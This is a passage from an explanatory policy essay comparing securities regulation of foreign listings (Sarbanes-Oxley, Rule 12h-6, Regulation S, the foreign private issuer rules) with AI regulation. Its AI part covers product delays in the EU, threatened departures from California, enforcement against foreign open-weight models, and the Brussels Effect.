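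Large companies choosing between an American exchange and London's Main Market were no less likely to list in the United States than before. If anything, those considering Nasdaq became slightly more likely to choose it. Small companies choosing between Nasdaq and the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), London's exchange for smaller firms, became less likely to list in the United States. Piotroski and Srinivasan collected much of the data on these small companies by hand because the usual databases leave them out.

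They also used listing choices from before the act to model where later companies would list. Nearly half of the fall in the American share of listings came from changes in the kinds of companies seeking a foreign listing, and would have happened without the act. The companies that listed in London when the model predicted New York had a combined market value of about $36.5 billion. They were smaller and less profitable than those that did list in the United States, and more often came from rich countries, where bonding is worth less. A smaller group, worth about $24.6 billion, listed in the United States when the model predicted London. Nearly all came from emerging markets. The United States lost some small companies and gained some larger ones that wanted the stricter rules.

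Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz reached a similar conclusion with different methods in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, a 2007 working paper that the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2009. Foreign listings on American exchanges fell about 10 percent, from 960 in 2000 to 866 in 2005, and commentators blamed the act. But foreign listings on London's Main Market fell by a third between 1997 and 2005, from 491 to 327, without any such law. London's overall growth came from AIM, which had 242 foreign listings by 2005. The typical AIM company was too small to have listed on an American exchange even in the 1990s.

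Doidge and colleagues also estimated how many companies would have listed in the United States if companies had kept choosing where to list as they did before Sarbanes-Oxley. Using 1990 to 2001 as the base period, they found no shortfall. Using 1997 to 2001, they found one in 2004 and 2005, but London's shortfall was larger. The result depends somewhat on the base period, but neither estimate gives much support to the claim that the act drove companies to London. In every year from 1990 to 2005, companies listed on American exchanges were also worth more than similar companies without such listings, while a London listing brought no premium. The American premium showed no convincing sign of decline over the period.

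The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Doidge and colleagues relied on a database that omits many of the small companies in which Piotroski and Srinivasan found an effect. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* also suggests that the act may have helped fast-growing companies from poorly governed countries. Comparing New York with London leaves out companies that gave up on a foreign listing, raised money privately or went to Hong Kong, so the act may have deterred more companies than either study implies.

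*The Political Economy of Global Stock Exchange Competition* (2025) argues that most firms cannot choose among national rules for a prominent foreign listing, and that private capital increasingly competes with stock markets as a source of money. A company that dislikes the SEC's rules can stay private more easily than it can list in London.

### Which companies left when leaving became easier

Until 2007, a foreign company that delisted from an American exchange could still owe the SEC reports for years. To stop reporting, it generally had to show that fewer than 300 U.S. residents held its shares. That count included American customers whose shares were held through banks and brokers, whom American private companies usually don't have to count toward the 2,000-holder limit.

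In March 2007 the SEC adopted Rule 12h-6, which replaced this count with a test of trading. A foreign company can now leave if Americans account for no more than 5 percent of worldwide trading in its shares. For example, a Danish company whose 2,000 American shareholders do 3 percent of the trading can now leave, though the old test would have prevented it. For at least the past year, the company must also have filed reports, made no registered sale of shares, and kept a listing abroad. A company therefore can't raise money from the American public and stop reporting a few months later.

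The SEC made it easier for foreign companies to leave its regime partly because it feared that the old rule discouraged them from entering. Any regime that is hard to leave may deter companies in the same way.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2008), in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, studied 59 companies that announced their departure in the first six months. If Sarbanes-Oxley had made an American listing a burden, the companies that left should have been those it hurt most, and their share prices should have risen when they announced they were leaving. If companies list to raise money for growth, those that left should have had little growth left to fund.

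The second explanation fits better. The 59 companies had grown more slowly than other foreign companies on American exchanges, and their shares had done worse for several years. Their share prices had not reacted worse to the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley than those of the companies that stayed. When they announced their departure, the average price change was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero, though significantly more than half of the prices fell. Prices fell more for companies with better prospects, whose investors presumably had more to lose from weaker protection.

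With only 59 companies, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the act. Earlier figures suggest there was an effect. Piotroski and Srinivasan cite a count by Marosi and Massoud in which 96 foreign companies ended their SEC registration from 2002 to 2005, compared with 22 in the previous 12 years. But under the old test, only companies with very few American shareholders could leave. They had the least to gain from an American listing, so even a modest new cost might have led them to leave.

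### Regulation S and the shares that came back

American companies can also sell shares to foreigners without moving their headquarters or their listing. Regulation S, which the SEC adopted in 1990, exempts a sale from registration if it takes place outside the United States and the seller doesn't promote it to Americans. Goldman Sachs relied on this exemption when it moved its Facebook offering to foreign clients in 2011.

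The reasoning is that American registration exists to protect American buyers, and other countries can protect their own. This holds only if the shares stay abroad. Without some restriction, someone who bought a share in Geneva on Monday could sell it in New York on Tuesday, because it is identical to the shares already trading there. An American investor would then own a share from an offering that had no prospectus.

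At first, shares in an American company that already filed reports with the SEC had to stay abroad for only 40 days, and some small companies took advantage of this in the 1990s. In an invented example, Maple's shares trade at $10 in New York, and it sells a million new ones at $7 to a shell company on a Caribbean island. After 40 days the shell sells them in New York. So many new shares push the price down, but the shell still gets an average of $9 and makes $2 million. The shell could instead make $3 million before costs, whatever happened to the price, by borrowing Maple shares during the 40 days, selling them at $10 and later repaying the loan with the shares it bought at $7. Maple gets $7 million quickly, while its existing shareholders and the Americans who end up with the new shares bear the losses.

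In some of these deals the foreign buyer gave a promissory note and paid it off from the proceeds of the American sale, so it risked no money. In 1995 the SEC warned that sales like these were part of a plan to evade registration and did not qualify for the exemption. From 1996 it required companies to report their offshore share sales promptly, so existing shareholders could at least learn that the new shares existed.

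In 1998 the SEC amended the rule to extend the period from 40 days to one year for American companies' shares. It also required buyers to agree not to hedge, which ruled out selling borrowed shares. Companies also had to refuse to record transfers that broke the restrictions. In 2008 the SEC cut the period to six months for companies that file regular reports.

A long holding period works because it exposes the buyer to loss. Anyone who must keep Maple's shares for a year will want to know whether Maple will still be in business, and won't buy them just to pass them on. The holding period also frees regulators from having to prove what the buyer intended, which they had to do under the 1995 warning. The drawback is that someone with a genuine reason to resell early must also wait.

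### Companies that are foreign on paper

The SEC also places lighter duties on a "foreign private issuer" listed in New York than on an American company. The foreign issuer doesn't have to file quarterly reports, has longer to file its annual one, can use international accounting standards, and is exempt from American rules on shareholder votes and on sharing information selectively with investors.

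According to Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*, a company incorporated outside the United States qualifies as a foreign private issuer unless Americans hold more than half of its voting shares and it also meets at least one of three other conditions. These are that most of its directors or most of its executives are American citizens or residents, that more than half of its assets are in the United States, or that it runs its business mainly from there.

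An American company with mostly American shareholders therefore can't get the lighter duties just by reincorporating in the Cayman Islands. But a company with its factories and managers in China can incorporate there, sell all its shares in New York and still qualify. This has become the usual pattern. In 2003, the companies filing the annual report for foreign issuers came most often from Canada and Britain. By 2023, they were most often incorporated in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in mainland China. Most foreign private issuers' shares now trade almost entirely in the United States.

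The lighter duties for foreign private issuers are based on the assumption that a regulator at home supervises the company and that its shares trade mainly abroad. In June 2025, the SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) opened a review of whether the definition still covers the companies it was meant for. The options include lowering the 50 percent limit on American ownership, requiring some trading abroad, requiring a listing on a major foreign exchange, and accepting only companies from countries with strong oversight. A foreign trading requirement would be harder to meet on paper than a foreign incorporation requirement, because investors abroad would have to trade the shares. It could also impose the full duties on a properly supervised foreign company whose shares are popular with Americans.

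A change would also affect offshore sales. Pinsent Masons points out that a company losing the status could fall into a stricter category under Regulation S, which would place new limits on shares flowing back into the United States.

The review has not yet produced new rules. The SEC largely left foreign private issuers out of its 2026 proposals to lighten reporting because it wanted to finish the review first. Mondaq's *Client Update* reports that the agency scheduled a proposal for October 2026 on its agenda, but A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), a November 23 survey of SEC rulemaking, does not list one.

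### AI products withheld from Europe

AI companies have repeatedly launched products late in the EU or left it out. Only some have named the law responsible.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks | Data protection, after an order from the Italian regulator |
| Google's Bard (2023) | Arrived in July, two months after most other countries | Data protection, according to the Irish regulator |
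| Apple Intelligence (2024) | Arrived on iPhones about five months late | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that read images (2024–2025) | Meta's license excludes people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator (2024) | Arrived in February 2025, more than two months late | No specific law |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods (2025) | Arrived about three months late | The Digital Markets Act |
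| ChatGPT Health (2026) | Not available at launch | No specific law |

The AI Act is not among the stated reasons, and it is an unlikely cause of most of these delays because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, five days after those duties took effect. OpenAI also left out the United Kingdom when it launched Sora and ChatGPT Health, though the AI Act doesn't apply there. The UK does have a data protection law much like the EU's.

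Apple's case is the clearest. Apple said it was holding back its AI features in Europe because the Digital Markets Act might force it to open them to rivals' products in ways that would harm privacy and security. But Europeans could use the features on Macs from October 2024. The Digital Markets Act's special duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, whereas the AI Act and data protection law make no such distinction.

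Meta's case is less clear. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was data protection, specifically whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts, not the AI Act. The amount of computation used to train the models supports this. The largest withheld model, part of Llama 3.2, was built on a text model that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, which is below the AI Act's upper threshold. Two months before Llama 3.2, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, although it took almost four times the threshold. If Meta had been worried mainly about the AI Act's heaviest duties, it would have held back Llama 3.1 405B.

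Excluding the EU may not take Meta outside the AI Act. The Llama 4 license denies rights to people and companies based in the EU but lets anyone there use products that others build with the models. An American software company could therefore put Llama 4 in an app and sell it in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company would become the model's provider, with the provider's duties, if Meta had clearly excluded the EU market. The license probably does not clearly exclude it, because it expressly allows European customers, so Meta may still have those duties despite giving up European developers.

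Companies have a reason to blame regulation for delays that have other causes, such as a shortage of chips or an unfinished translation, because the complaint may help weaken the law. A regulator's account, like the Irish one about Bard, is therefore better evidence than a company's. Most of these products reached Europe within a few months, so the companies were usually delaying their release there while they dealt with the rules.

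Threats to leave the EU altogether have led to even less. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

### Threats to leave California

Opponents of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, often warned that it would drive the industry out of the state. In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. Wiener, the bill's author, replied that moving would make no difference, since the bill applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, called the talk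 of moving headquarters "theater".

Wiener was right about the developers' legal position. The warning makes more sense as a claim about founders, who may choose another state because they dislike California's politics or expect stricter laws later. California would then lose jobs and tax revenue even if the move didn't lower the company's compliance costs.

No frontier developer has publicly said that it left California, or withdrew a model there, because of SB 53. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state, but they were worried about the Attorney General's scrutiny of the company's plan to restructure its nonprofit. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The framework it published in 2026 to satisfy California, New York and Illinois suggests that it expects to keep selling in all three.

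SB 53 gives the largest developers little reason to leave, because many already wrote documents like those it requires. The lack of departures therefore doesn't show that companies would tolerate any law. Under the stricter SB 1047, some might have thought it worthwhile to withdraw, at least for a free model that brought in no revenue.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so anyone can download and run it. When the developer is abroad and has no office, staff or bank account in the jurisdiction, a market-access trigger may apply but have little effect.

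In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's files from other websites and run them on their own computers.

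DeepSeek's V3 model was trained with too little compute to trigger the heaviest duties for frontier models, so better enforcement abroad would not bring it or similar models under those duties. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's upper threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

Suppose instead that a foreign laboratory publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and ignores California's law. If its revenue is high enough for a penalty to apply, the Attorney General can sue, but an American court must first accept that it has jurisdiction over the company. Even if the state wins, it may find no assets in the United States to seize, and foreign courts often refuse to enforce another government's penalties. The European Commission could order the model's withdrawal from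 the market, and a website that hosts the files might comply, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

The SEC could restrict shares sold offshore because a company keeps a list of its owners and can refuse to record a transfer. Nobody keeps such a list for a downloaded file, so a regulator cannot impose a holding period on it. The same is true of American and European open-weight models once people have copied them, but regulators can still question and fine their developers.

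Many foreign developers do have reasons to comply. Alibaba publishes models but also sells cloud services in Europe, and the Chinese companies that answered the AI Office's first requests for information presumably wanted to stay on good terms with it. Enforcement is weakest against a laboratory that gives its model away and sells nothing.

Governments can instead put duties on businesses within their reach. McKernon and colleagues, for example, proposed fining companies that build unregistered models into their products. A foreign developer that refused to register would then lose those customers, even if it was never taken to court. The fines would not stop a criminal from running the model at home. They would also hurt start-ups that depend on cheap foreign models and can't make the developers register.

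When a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can learn some of what a transparency report should contain without the developer's help. CAISI, the federal testing center, could test DeepSeek's models without relying on the company's own results. Officials can repeat such tests whenever they like, which is harder when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. But the tests won't reveal what the company knew before release or how it trained the model, and officials can't start until the weights are public.

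### Large markets that export their rules

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that a large market's strict rules often spread to the rest of the world, because companies would rather make one product that satisfies the strictest important regulator than make several. This contrasts with the usual fear that strict rules drive companies away. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, and its officials must be both able to enforce rules and willing to set strict ones. The rules must cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. And it must be impractical or too expensive for a company to follow the rules in that market alone.

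The last condition matters most for AI. When a rule restricts what a product may do, a company can easily limit the effect to one region by switching a feature off there, as Apple and OpenAI did. A training run is much harder to divide. If a developer has to remove certain material from its training data for the EU, it must either train a second model at great expense or give everyone the same one. For this reason, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, predicted that parts of the EU's rules would spread, with the effect varying by type of product.

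Once a company publishes a transparency report for California, someone in Kenya can read it too. The EU's Model Reports stay with the AI Office, so nobody else learns from them directly. But the testing behind them may also benefit people outside the EU, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability while preparing a report may fix it in the version it sells everywhere.

The studies of foreign listings are partly consistent with Bradford's argument. Large companies kept coming to New York after the rules became stricter, and some came because of the stricter rules. They came because American investors offered something that London didn't, and the companies that left no longer needed it. A developer that depends on European business customers will probably write the documents the EU requires. One that gives its model away, or earns almost everything in China, has much less reason to,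 so the developers least likely to comply are also those whose models are hardest to recall.
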